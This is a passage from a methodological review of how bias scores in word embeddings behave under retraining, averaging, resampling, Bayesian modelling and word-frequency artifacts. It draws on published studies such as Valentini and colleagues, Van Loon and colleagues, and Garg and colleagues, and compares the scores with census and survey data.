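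In these GloVe vectors, 774 of the 1,000 most frequent words leaned towards men. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that the bias score in GloVe changes steadily with frequency, from male for the most common words to female for rarer ones. Any rule that favours frequent words, including salience, could therefore also add words to the men's list in GloVe for reasons that have little to do with stereotypes.

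In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo repeated the 2022 procedure on vectors from five newer models made by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They again formed 11 clusters for each gender but had GPT-3.5 write the labels. The table shows how many models each theme appeared in, judging by the published labels.

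| Theme | Among women's clusters | Among men's clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Names of that gender | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion or beauty | 5 | 0 |
| Health | 4 | 0 |
| Sexual content | 3 | 0 |
| Sports | 0 | 4 |
| Business | 2 | 3 |
| Technology | 2 | 3 |
| War | 0 | 1 |

Fashion and beauty appeared for women in every model, as they had in GloVe, so that association is unlikely to be an artifact of one embedding. Technology was much less consistent. In the OpenAI model, it appeared in both the women's and the men's clusters. In a direct test on 622 words related to large technology companies, three models associated most of the words with men, the OpenAI model associated them with women, and the fifth showed little difference.

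These disagreements don't show the effect of retraining, since the five models differ in their design and training text. They may partly reflect a general lean in the vectors towards one gender. In the OpenAI model, 63 per cent of the 100,000 most frequent words leaned towards women, while in the other four most leaned towards men. When most of a vocabulary leans one way, ordinary subjects will end up among that gender's clusters. The OpenAI model's clusters for women included "Logistics & Delivery" and "Locations & Landmarks", which are hard to read as stereotypes. Chuthamsatid and colleagues also note that some labels, such as "Verbs" and "General Words", don't describe a theme.

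### Choosing the words by counting

A researcher can avoid much of the instability by using the embedding only to group words, not to select them. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, collected about 16,000 celebrity news articles and 284,000 student reviews of computer science professors. They knew whether each text was about a woman or a man, so they could test whether each word occurred more often in texts about one gender than the other. They used the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of words tested. More than 500 words passed in the celebrity articles and more than 200 in the reviews.

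Retraining an embedding can't change these lists, because only the next step uses one. In that step, the researchers trained word2vec vectors on each collection and grouped the selected words with k-means, keeping the best of 50 runs. An unlucky training run could put a word in the wrong cluster but could not make it look biased. The lists may still depend on particular documents, since a few long articles can raise a count. The method also needs texts that are each about one person of known gender, which rules out a general discussion forum.

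Chang and McKeown clustered words associated with women and words associated with men together, so a cluster could contain both. In the celebrity articles, a cluster of clothing words had 25 words associated with women and none associated with men, while a film cluster had four associated with women and 16 with men. Another cluster contained "boyfriend" and "hubby", which were more common in articles about women, and "wife" and "girlfriend", which were more common in articles about men. Articles about both genders mentioned partners, and only the partner's gender differed. If the researchers had clustered the two lists separately, as in the Reddit studies, they would have had to notice this connection themselves.

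They also tested whether the clusters made sense to people. Annotators saw four words from one cluster and a fifth chosen at random from the vocabulary, and had to pick out the intruder. Random guesses would be right 20 per cent of the time. Across all clusters, the annotators were right 53 per cent of the time for the celebrity articles and 49 per cent for the reviews. For the eight tightest clusters in each collection, the rates were 73 and 60 per cent. Many of the clusters were therefore only loosely coherent, even though every word in them had been selected by a statistical test.

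## What averaging can and cannot correct

Researchers who group words into concepts usually report one average score for each group. The Reddit studies did not measure how much steadier this average is than a single word's score, but a short calculation gives a good idea. The gain in stability depends partly on how many words the group contains and partly on whether their errors are independent. If retraining shifts every word's score in the same direction, the average shifts too.

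### The variance of an average

Suppose a researcher retrains an embedding many times and calculates the bias scores of the same n words in every model. Each word's score varies from model to model with a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two words have a correlation of r. The variance of the words' total is the sum of n variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². Dividing the total by n to get the mean divides its variance by n²:

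Var(mean) = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As the group grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero but r stays the same, so the standard deviation of the mean cannot fall below s√r.

With invented values of s = 0.05 and r = 0.3, the variance for two words is 0.0025 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.001625, which gives a standard deviation of 0.040. For eight words the standard deviation is 0.031, and no number of words can bring it below 0.027. The table compares this case with cases where the errors are independent or highly correlated.

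| Words in the group | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.027 | 0.045 |

With r = 0.3, a bias score of −0.08 is 1.6 standard deviations from zero for a single word, 2.0 for a pair and 2.6 for a group of eight. Grouping therefore helps, but clusters of about two words, like those on r/TheRedPill, would reduce the standard deviation by only a fifth.

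The formula applies only when all the words are equally unstable. If some are less stable than others, adding a word can make the average less stable. Suppose a common word's score has a standard deviation of 0.02, a rare word's score has one of 0.08, and the correlation between them is again 0.3. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.044, more than twice that of the common word alone. WEAT gives every word equal weight, which is one reason Brunet and colleagues found WEAT's results so sensitive to articles about astronomy.

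A researcher could drop the less reliable words or give them less weight. Du and colleagues found, for example, that singular gender pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were usually more reliable across random seeds than plural ones such as "boys" and "girls". But dropping or reweighting words also changes what the list represents.

### Why words share errors

When r is 0.3, each word's error combines a part shared by every word in a given model, with a standard deviation of 0.027, and a part specific to that word, with a standard deviation of 0.042. Averaging over more words reduces the word-specific part but not the shared part.

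The seed words are one source of shared error, because every target word's score uses the same vectors for seed words such as "she" and "he". If a training run happens to place "she" closer to words about cooking, then "oven", "recipe" and "dinner" will all look more feminine in that model. Averaging over more cooking words won't correct this. Adding more seed words might, but they may share errors too, since words like "she" and "her" occur in many of the same sentences.

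A document also affects several words at once. In the earlier example, "pregnancy" moved towards the vocabulary of schools whenever a bootstrap sample included the long court opinion about a teacher who lost her post. "Maternity" and "childbirth" would probably move with it, since the opinion would use them too.

Randomness in training can have a similar effect even when the documents stay the same. The program fits words with similar contexts to the same context vectors, so an error in those vectors affects all those words.

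Averaging helps less when words' errors are correlated, which is a problem for concept clusters. K-means groups words with similar vectors, which usually means that they occur in similar contexts and often in the same documents. Their errors are therefore likely to be more correlated than those of words from across the vocabulary. A tight cluster is the easiest to interpret as one idea, but it probably gains the least from averaging. The Reddit papers don't report r, the correlation between words' errors, but anyone with 20 retrained models can estimate it by correlating two words' scores across the models.

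### Averaging over words, random seeds or bootstrap samples

Researchers can also average over models instead of words. Suppose random variation in training gives a bias score a standard deviation of 0.02, and the choice of documents independently contributes a standard deviation of 0.04. A score from one model then has a total standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.045.

Averaging over random seeds reduces only the variation due to training. Du and colleagues averaged their 32 models to reduce this variation before comparing scoring rules. With 20 seeds, the training part falls from 0.02 to 0.004, but the total falls only from 0.045 to 0.040. The average will still look steady if the researcher repeats the process with 20 new seeds, because all 40 models were trained on the same documents.

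With bootstrap samples, both the documents and the random choices vary from model to model, so the scores in this example would have a standard deviation of about 0.045. If the researcher averaged 20 of them and then repeated the procedure on the same corpus, each average would typically differ from their common mean by only 0.045/√20, or 0.010. This explains how Antoniak and Mimno could report stable averages even though the individual models disagreed.

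However, the margin of error for a claim about the authors comes from the spread of the individual scores, not from the 0.010. That spread estimates the uncertainty from having only one corpus. All 20 bootstrap samples come from the same corpus, so if it happens to contain an unusual set of documents, most of the samples will too. More bootstrap samples give a more precise estimate of the average for this corpus, but they add no new documents.

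Dividing that spread by √20 is therefore a serious mistake, but an easy one to make because it would be correct for 20 independent measurements. Suppose the average score is −0.08. Two standard deviations of the individual scores on either side give a range from −0.17 to 0.01, which includes zero. The mistaken division narrows the range to between −0.10 and −0.06, which makes the bias look certain.

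The spread slightly overstates the uncertainty of the average, because it includes training noise that averaging has mostly removed. A researcher who has also trained models on the unchanged corpus can subtract that noise: √(0.045² − 0.02²) = 0.040.

Twenty models are enough for a steady mean but give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from 20 of them is typically off by about 16 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for 100. Each bootstrap sample also omits over a third of the documents. The average may therefore differ from the score of a model trained on the full corpus, particularly for rare words, so both are worth reporting.

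| Averaging over | Reduces | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Each word's own error | Errors the words share |
| Random seeds | Chance in training | Dependence on the documents and the word lists |
| Bootstrap samples | Chance in training and in the resampling | Uncertainty from having one corpus, which the spread estimates, and dependence on the word lists |

None of these averages reduces errors that shift all the words in the same direction in every model, such as those caused by word frequency.

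### What an average hides

Eight words that each score −0.05 have the same mean as two words at −0.20 and six at zero, but only the first set would support a claim about the concept rather than about two of its words. Readers can distinguish the two cases if each word's score is published, or at least the number of words on each side of zero.

An average over models can be misleading too. Suppose a word scores −0.10 whenever a bootstrap sample includes one particular document and zero whenever it doesn't. The document is missing from about 37 per cent of samples, so the average is −0.063, a score no model produced. A plot of the individual scores would show two clumps, and the researcher could then look for the document responsible.

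WEAT loses further detail because it subtracts one average from another. Suppose flower names have a mean pleasantness score of 0.10 and insect names 0.02. The difference is 0.08, the same as if flower names scored 0.04 and insect names −0.04, but only in the second case are insect names closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) describes ML-EAT, a 2024 variant by Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe that reports bias at several levels instead of as one number.

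The same paper describes CEAT, a 2021 variant by Guo and Caliskan for language models that compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. CEAT treats the context as a random effect, which means it treats the sentences containing a word as a sample and counts differences between them towards the uncertainty of the result.

### Intervals from resampling the words

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions. Its meaning depends on whether the researcher imagines repeatedly choosing the words, choosing the documents, or training the model.

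*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses a WEAT-style score to measure how strongly words about home, work and politics were associated with women or men in historical embeddings. Single words can have a large influence on the score when a list is short, so the researchers bootstrapped the word lists for each year, recalculated the score 1,000 times, and took 95 per cent intervals that reflect the choice of words.

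This procedure takes little computation because it needs no retraining, but it does not capture the errors that words share. Within one model, a shared error shifts every word's score by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the differences between them. In the earlier example of eight words with s = 0.05 and r = 0.3, if the true scores were identical, resampling the words in a single model would give a standard error of about 0.014, less than half the actual 0.031. Real words also have different true scores, which widens the interval, but the extra width does not measure how much the result would change with retraining.

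Standard errors are also unreliable for very short lists. When a program draws two words with replacement from a list of two, it picks the same word twice half the time. The resulting standard error is about 29 per cent smaller than the usual formula gives, and that formula is itself unreliable with two observations.

### Modelling individual words

In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2024), Alicja Dobrzeniecka and Rafal Urbaniak argue more broadly against single-number measures of bias. They criticise WEAT and a related measure, MAC, which averages the cosine distances between target words and sets of attribute words. They argue that the usual significance calculations treat averages as if they were individual observations and resample very few of them.

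To test this, they applied the usual methods to data simulated from a null model, which has no intended bias. They easily obtained results similar to the published ones, and they conclude that the methods create false confidence.

A calculation for WEAT shows why this is plausible. If each side has eight target words and all 16 scores are random draws from the same bell curve, the effect size will have a standard deviation of 0.5. About one test in nine will then give an effect of at least 0.8 in either direction, which is large by a common convention.

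Averaging over attribute words can also make an effect look larger. If the cosines between individual words have a standard deviation of 0.10, averages of eight independent cosines have a standard deviation of 0.035. A difference of 0.05 between two groups of target words is then 0.5 standard deviations for individual cosines and 1.4 for averages. An effect size based on averages does not show how much the individual cosines of the two groups overlap.

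The criticism applies less directly to WEAT's p-value, since the permutation test allows for chance differences among the target words. But every target word's score depends on the same attribute words, so one badly chosen attribute word introduces another shared error, and reshuffling the target words would not reveal it.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a hierarchical Bayesian model as an alternative. It treats the distance between each pair of words as a separate observation instead of averaging first, and it estimates associations for both single words and whole categories. For each quantity it estimates, the model produces a posterior distribution, which describes how probable the possible values are given the data, the model and the researcher's starting assumptions. A 95 per cent credible interval contains 95 per cent of that probability.

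Such a model draws uncertain estimates towards the overall average. In a simple version, the estimate for one word is

estimate = k × (word's own mean) + (1 − k) × (overall mean), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between words, σ is that of the individual observations, and n is the number of observations for the word. Suppose the overall mean is −0.02, one word's own mean is −0.08, τ is 0.03 and σ is 0.10. With five observations, k is 0.31 and the estimate is −0.039, so the model attributes most of the word's extra bias to chance. With 50 observations, k is 0.82 and the estimate is −0.069.

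This correction is especially important for words that a program selected for their high scores. If errors are as large as the true differences between words, and the average word has no bias, the selected words' true scores will average only half their measured scores. A plain average of the selected words does not remove this exaggeration.

The researchers applied their model to word lists for religion, gender and race from earlier work, using Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors. They also used it to examine a method for removing bias from the Reddit vectors. They added lists of neutral control words. Controls matter because a cosine of 0.15 between a religious group and a set of insulting words is little evidence of bias if the group's cosine with neutral words is also 0.15.

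These credible intervals are wide mainly because individual words differ so much from one another. Such a model takes the vectors as given, so it can't show how the scores would change if someone retrained the embedding on other documents.

### Error margins from one GloVe model

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* introduced GloVe-V, which calculates the uncertainty of word vectors without retraining. It holds a trained model's context vectors and the adjustments for each word at their final values. A weighted regression then gives each word's vector. The regression predicts the word's logged counts from the context vectors, and its coefficients are the word's coordinates.

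Regression has a standard formula for the uncertainty of its coefficients. In the notation of the first section, it is

Cov(wᵢ) = σᵢ² [Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) w̃ⱼ w̃ⱼᵀ]⁻¹

The sum runs over every context word j that occurs near word i. The result is a table with the variance of each coordinate and the covariances between them. The term σᵢ² measures how badly the finished vector fits the word's counts:

σᵢ² = [1 / (m − D)] Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (log Xᵢⱼ − bᵢ − b̃ⱼ − wᵢ · w̃ⱼ)²

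where m is the number of different context words and D is the number of dimensions.

If vectors had only one dimension, the variance would be σᵢ² divided by the sum of f(Xᵢⱼ) w̃ⱼ². Suppose σᵢ is 0.5 and each context word contributes 1 to the sum. A word with 100 context words then has a standard error of 0.05, and a word with 400 has 0.025. Higher weights also reduce the standard error for frequent words, since the usual f gives a pair with a count of 100 about 32 times the weight of a pair with a count of one.

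To get from vectors to a bias score, GloVe-V uses the delta method. It calculates how much the score changes when each coordinate of each word changes slightly, collects these rates of change for word i in a vector dᵢ, and combines them with the uncertainties:

Var(score) = Σ dᵢᵀ Cov(wᵢ) dᵢ

For scores that don't suit this approach, an analyst can draw random vectors from the estimated distributions and recalculate the score each time. Both methods are far quicker than retraining. Each GloVe model the researchers trained on the Corpus of Historical American English for 1900–1999 took about 40 minutes on 48 processor cores, so the 100 bootstrap models they trained for comparison would take about 67 hours if trained one after another.

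GloVe-V's speed depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that words' errors are independent once the context vectors are fixed, so its formula for a score's variance has no terms linking one word's error to another's. The formula does account for shared seed words, since each seed word's rates of change include its effect on every target word. But it leaves out error in the context vectors, which could move many words together. In the earlier example, treating eight words' errors as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.018 for their mean instead of 0.031. The intervals for averages over long lists may therefore be too narrow.

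GloVe-V also treats the mismatch between vectors and counts as random noise. Some of it may be systematic, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce every count in a table of many thousands of words.

The method works only for GloVe and needs the table of counts, which rules out many ready-made embeddings. Each word must also have more context words than the embedding has dimensions. In a *New York Times* collection that the researchers describe as relatively small, the method could provide error margins for 96 per cent of words when the embedding had 50 dimensions, but only 36 per cent when it had 300.

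### What the margins did to published comparisons

The researchers ranked healthcare occupations by their similarity to "doctor". The top three did not differ significantly from one another, nor did those in fourth to tenth place. The difference between "surgeon" and "dentist" had a p-value of 0.10. The ranking alone does not show that the order within these groups is uncertain.

Of the three WEAT results compared for gender, the association of men with career words and women with family words had the largest effect size. It was significantly larger than the effect for mathematics and the arts (p < 0.001), but not significantly larger than the effect for science and the arts (p = 0.11). The career and science effects may still differ, but the corpus isn't enough to tell which is larger.

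Racial bias was harder to measure because the test relied on surnames, many of them rare. It measured whether Asian surnames lay closer than white ones to 20 words that describe people as outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". Earlier researchers usually dropped rare surnames because their vectors are unreliable. The GloVe-V team instead added over 1,300 surnames from immigration cases at San Francisco between 1910 and 1940, and included the rare names' wider error margins in the uncertainty of the average.

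The apparent bias was larger for the more frequent surnames, so a list limited to those would have exaggerated it. The researchers suggest that the most frequent names often belong to historical figures such as Mao, who do not represent Asian people in general well. The error margins allowed the use of a broader list, which changed the size of the apparent bias.

When the researchers calculated the same bias separately for each decade, they found no significant trend. They recommend similar checks for published claims about change over time, including those in a well-known 2018 study by Garg and colleagues. However, a single decade contains much less text than the whole century, so the decade-by-decade analysis could have missed a real but modest trend.

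### Credible intervals for skip-gram vectors

*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) argues that GloVe-V is not rigorous because it fixes the context vectors, and that it fails for rare words, which make up most of a vocabulary. The paper's method, designed for SGNS, treats both word and context vectors as uncertain. It assumes that coordinates are probably close to zero, combines this assumption with the evidence from real and fake word pairs, and draws many complete embeddings from the resulting posterior distribution. A researcher can calculate a cosine in every draw and take the middle 95 per cent of the values as a credible interval.

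A Gibbs sampler produces the draws. It alternates between drawing new word vectors while the context vectors are held fixed and drawing new context vectors while the word vectors are held fixed. Each step amounts to a separate logistic regression for every word, so a computer can process many words in parallel.

One obstacle to averaging is that very different sets of coordinates can fit the text equally well. Reversing the sign of every coordinate, for example, changes none of the products between word and context vectors. Averaging the raw vectors over all the equally good solutions would therefore give zero. Yrjänäinen and colleagues prevented this by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions, and found that the choice of vectors made no difference. Researchers who average over retrained models face the same obstacle. They can safely average the bias scores, but they need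 to align the models before averaging the vectors.

They tested the intervals on simulated data, where they knew the true probability of each word pair. An accurate 90 per cent interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Method | Share of 90% intervals containing the true value, lowest to highest across settings |
|---|---|
| Gibbs sampler | 89.4–90.1% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower standard method | 88.7–90.4% |
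| Mean-field variational inference, a fast approximation | 79.5–93.5% |
| Laplace approximation, a bell curve around the best-fitting embedding | 33.6–99.5% |

The fast approximation was overconfident with large amounts of data. The Laplace approximation improved with more data and came within five percentage points of the target in every setting with a million observations. These tests used vocabularies of only 100 or 200 words and at most 20 dimensions, and they checked the probabilities of word pairs, not bias scores.

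Averaging over draws also improved the embedding. The researchers trained embeddings on speeches from the US Congress and scored how well they predicted unseen word pairs, with higher scores being better. With 100,000 observations, the average of the Gibbs draws scored −0.76 and the single best-fitting embedding scored −0.89. With five million, the scores were −0.655 and −0.663. The benefit was greatest when data were scarce, but neither embedding was useful in the smallest test, because guessing 50 per cent for every pair would have scored −0.69.

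The sampler is still slow, taking about 37 seconds per draw, or more than ten hours for 1,000 draws, on a set of film ratings with 603 titles, 100 dimensions and a million observations. For the speeches, the researchers kept only the 5,000 most common words, a limit that would exclude many surnames and much of a community's slang. Yrjänäinen and colleagues criticise the document bootstrap for the computation it requires, but for a few million words of newspaper text, training 20 ordinary models may well be quicker than running the sampler.

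The Gibbs sampler and the document bootstrap also treat repeated words differently. SGNS counts every word pair as separate evidence, even when thousands of pairs come from the same document. The Gibbs sampler would therefore assign as little uncertainty to "Kowalczyk", the name from the earlier example that occurs in only one opinion, as to the equally frequent but scattered "hitherto", while the document bootstrap would assign more to "Kowalczyk". *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* recommends the document bootstrap for checking whether a result depends on particular documents, and GloVe-V for testing hypotheses about a fixed corpus. A claim about how a court's judges think, and not just about the opinions in the file, needs the document bootstrap even if the credible interval is narrow.

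## Word frequency and checks against outside data

A narrow interval means that a bias score would hardly change if a researcher retrained the model or redrew the documents, but the score may still not measure social bias. Measurement theory, the source of Du and colleagues' reliability tests, distinguishes reliability from validity, which is whether a measure captures what researchers take it to capture. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Repeated weighing won't reveal the error, but testing the scale with a known weight will.

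Bias scores can be checked against a text known to contain no bias, or against facts from outside the text, such as employment figures and surveys.

### Bias scores from shuffled text

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Francisco Valentini and three colleagues shuffled all 1.7 billion words of the English Wikipedia to make a text without bias. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes its context, so "nurse" occurs beside "she" only as often as expected by chance. A valid bias score should therefore be close to zero for every word. They trained SGNS and GloVe on five shuffles, scored the vocabulary with Caliskan and colleagues' eight seed words for each gender, and averaged each word's five scores.

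GloVe and SGNS both still showed bias when trained on the shuffled text. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences were associated with men, with large effect sizes, and the association grew stronger with frequency. Rarer words were associated with women in GloVe and slightly with men in SGNS. The shuffled text contains no stereotypes, so only the word frequencies can explain these scores.

The researchers suspect that the cause is the unequal frequency of the seed words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, and the full male list is about three times as common as the female one. Word vectors reflect frequency as well as meaning, so a common target word tends to lie closer to the more common seed words. The researchers regard the frequency gap as a kind of bias in itself, but it can be measured by counting words and should not affect a score meant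 to describe how a text portrays women and men.

They also tested a score that uses counts instead of vectors:

bias(w) = log [ P(w | female words) / P(w | male words) ]

Here P(w | female words) is the share of words near female seed words that are w. Suppose "nurse" makes up 30 of every 100,000 words near female seed words and 10 of every 100,000 near male ones. The ratio is 3, so the score is log 3, or 1.10. In a shuffled text, both shares are close to the share of "nurse" in the whole corpus, so the ratio is about 1 and the score is about zero, however common the words are. In the experiment, this score leaned slightly towards men at all frequencies but showed no clear trend with frequency.

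Counting has drawbacks too. It gives noisy scores for rare words, and it misses associations expressed through synonyms because it only records words that occur near the seed words.

### Changing the frequency of one word

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of a single seed word in unshuffled text. They deleted random sentences containing "he", cutting its count from 11.8 million to 1 million, then to 100,000 and then to 10,000, while the count of "she" stayed above 3 million. Because the deletions were random, "he" still occurred with the same words in roughly the same proportions. They retrained the embeddings each time and scored 4,384 target words with "she" and "he" as the only seed words.

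GloVe's scores changed the most. Common target words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words moved towards the less frequent one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more feminine than "hostess", and "lioness" looked more masculine than "wrestler". With fastText, every target word eventually leaned towards women. With SGNS, only the scores of common words changed much. The researchers found similar patterns when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor".

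The largest cut made "he" more than a thousand times rarer, so these reversals are an extreme case for pronouns. Frequency gaps of that size are more plausible between a common surname and a rare one.

Valentini and colleagues trained embeddings on shuffled text with 78 combinations of method and settings, and similarity depended on frequency in all of them, so the problem does not come from an unlucky choice of settings. Four further shuffles gave the same pattern. Frequency became a more prominent difference between the vectors as SGNS made more passes through the shuffled text. Extra passes had made neighbour lists more stable in Hellrich and Hahn's experiment, so the same change in training can both improve reliability and strengthen a false pattern.

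### Why averaging does not remove the error

A bias score from one model combines three parts:

score = real association + frequency effect + chance

Averaging a word's score over several models reduces the variation due to chance but not the effect of frequency. Suppose a word has no real association with gender, frequency shifts its score by −0.04, and chance adds a standard deviation of 0.05. In one model, the typical score is less than one standard deviation from zero, so a careful researcher would ignore it. The average of 20 such scores has a standard deviation of 0.011, so −0.04 is now more than three standard deviations from zero, and the false association looks certain.

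A larger group of words does not help either if frequency shifts all their scores the same way. The shuffling experiment shows this directly, because the frequency effect remained in scores averaged over five models and eight seed words for each gender.

WEAT partly protects against the frequency effect because it subtracts the associations of one set of target words from those of another. The effect largely cancels out if career words and family words are equally common, but it remains in the result if the career words are mostly common and the family words mostly rare.

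Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing seed words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random until the two groups are balanced. They admit that balancing every word in a long list is difficult. A simpler precaution is to compare the frequencies before interpreting the score. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* found that native and non-native group names differed greatly in how close they were to words of disgust. The study checked that the two sets of names had statistically similar frequencies, and concluded that frequency could not explain the difference.

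### Black names and regional prejudice

A false pattern of this kind can agree with outside data. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas to test whether WEAT could detect regional prejudice. They first trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. In each area's model, they used the lists of Caliskan and colleagues to measure whether Black names lay closer to unpleasant words than white names did. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the scores.

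They compared these scores with five outside measures. Implicit bias was measured by online Implicit Association Tests, with a median of 6,372 sessions per area. Explicit bias was the difference in how warmly the same people said they felt towards white and Black Americans. Data on racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action came from surveys of white respondents, and data on residential segregation came from published figures for 2010. The table gives the standardised regression coefficients for WEAT. Those in the first row are ordinary correlations.

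| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Social and economic | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All ten coefficients in the first two rows are statistically significant, but three of the five correlations are in the opposite direction from the one expected. Areas where white respondents expressed more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores on WEAT. A researcher who had looked only at implicit bias, with the usual controls for poverty, education, population and region, could have concluded that WEAT detects prejudice from tweets.

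Name frequency explains this combination. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place common words near common words and rare words near rare ones, so rare names sit closer to unpleasant words. Black names are rarer on Twitter where fewer Black Americans live, so WEAT gives those areas higher anti-Black scores regardless of what people there write. The Black share of the population is also related to many of the outside measures, which produces the correlations. Once the researchers controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones, none of the five coefficients was significant.

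Van Loon and colleagues call the anti-Black bias that WEAT detected "a complete methodological artifact", which slightly overstates their results. With 214 areas, a coefficient of 0.06 has a margin of error of at least 0.13 either way, so a modest real relationship could remain. The coefficient for segregation is no smaller when controlling for name frequency than when controlling for social and economic factors. The results for implicit and explicit bias also provide nearly the same evidence, since the two measures correlate at 0.89 across areas. Still, a simple count of names accounts for most of what WEAT seemed to show about attitudes, an error that long word lists and five repeated runs did not prevent.

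### Census data

Other comparisons with outside data are harder to explain by frequency. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared the Google News vectors with the share of women in US occupations in 2015. They averaged the vectors of each gender's seed words, then measured whether each occupation's vector was closer to the female or the male average. Each data point is therefore a single target word, such as "carpenter" or "librarian", measured against averages of several seed words.

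The share of women in an occupation accounted for about half the variation in the scores (r² = 0.499), a correlation of 0.71. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* gives the correlation as 0.50, apparently because it reports r² as r. Occupations with about as many women as men had scores near zero. Word frequency could produce this result only if occupation names became steadily rarer as the share of women rose, which seems unlikely.

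The results were weaker for historical text and for ethnicity. In separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, the relationship was always significant, but r² fell as low as 0.123. Occupations with equal numbers of men and women also lay closer to male words in every decade. Garg and colleagues interpret this as an additional bias against women, but the higher frequency of male pronouns could also produce it.

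For ethnicity, scores based on lists of surnames accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the Hispanic share of occupations but only 6.5 per cent of the variation in the Asian share. Surnames could not be used to test associations with Black Americans because Black and white Americans have too many surnames in common.

The claim about change over time rests on averages across all the occupations. The mean score moved towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of the jobs rose. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of individual occupations, because two series with only nine points each can easily rise together for unrelated reasons.

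An embedding could match employment figures because writers describe the workforce accurately or because they repeat stereotypes about it. To separate these explanations, Garg and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, used crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. When they predicted the embedding scores from both the ratings and the employment figures, the ratings remained strongly significant, but the employment figures were not significant (p > 0.2). The scores therefore seem to follow people's beliefs about an occupation more closely than its actual gender makeup.

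### Survey ratings

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, compared embeddings directly with people's beliefs. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, such as "steak" and "jazz", on scales from feminine to masculine, white to African American, and working class to upper class. They built each dimension in the embedding by averaging the differences between several pairs of opposite words, then measured each item's position on it. As in the census comparison, the targets are single words and the seed words are averaged. The table gives the correlations between these positions and the mean survey ratings for gender and race.

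| Embedding | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, web text | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| word2vec, Google Books | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.60. The gender result is impressive, though some items were easy. The researchers included first names from lists of names typical of one race and sex, and a man's name can be placed near "he" without any stereotype. The Google News vectors correctly ordered every pair of first names with clearly different racial ratings, but only 51.8 per cent of pairs of clothing items, which is close to chance.

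Kozlowski and colleagues also argue that a word's frequency has little effect on its position, which changes only if people use the word differently. The experiments with shuffled text and deleted sentences contradict this.

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, ran a broader test and found weaker agreement between embeddings and survey data. They asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as "judge", "brother" and "thug", and measured beliefs on 17 dimensions, including gender, age, race, goodness and association with institutions such as medicine. They compared these beliefs, and three earlier sets of survey data, with 12 ready-made embeddings, using several ways of scoring words. The average correlation across all the combinations was only 0.32.

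How well embeddings matched the survey depended more on the subject of the belief than on the method of measurement. The match was good for gender and for links to institutions, but poor for race. The best predictor of a good match was how much the identities differed from one another in the survey. Across dimensions, this variance correlated at 0.91 with how closely the embeddings matched the survey.

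Measurement theory explains why. If the true differences between words have a standard deviation of σ and the random errors have one of ε, the highest correlation one can expect with a perfect outside measure is

r = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

The highest correlation a score can be expected to have with outside data is the square root of the score's reliability. With errors of 0.05, the correlation can reach 0.89 if the true differences are 0.10, but only 0.51 if they are 0.03. An embedding can therefore seem poor at measuring racial beliefs because the chosen identities barely differ on race. Joseph and Morgan note that the results for gender and race might reverse with a list of identities strongly associated with race but not with gender.

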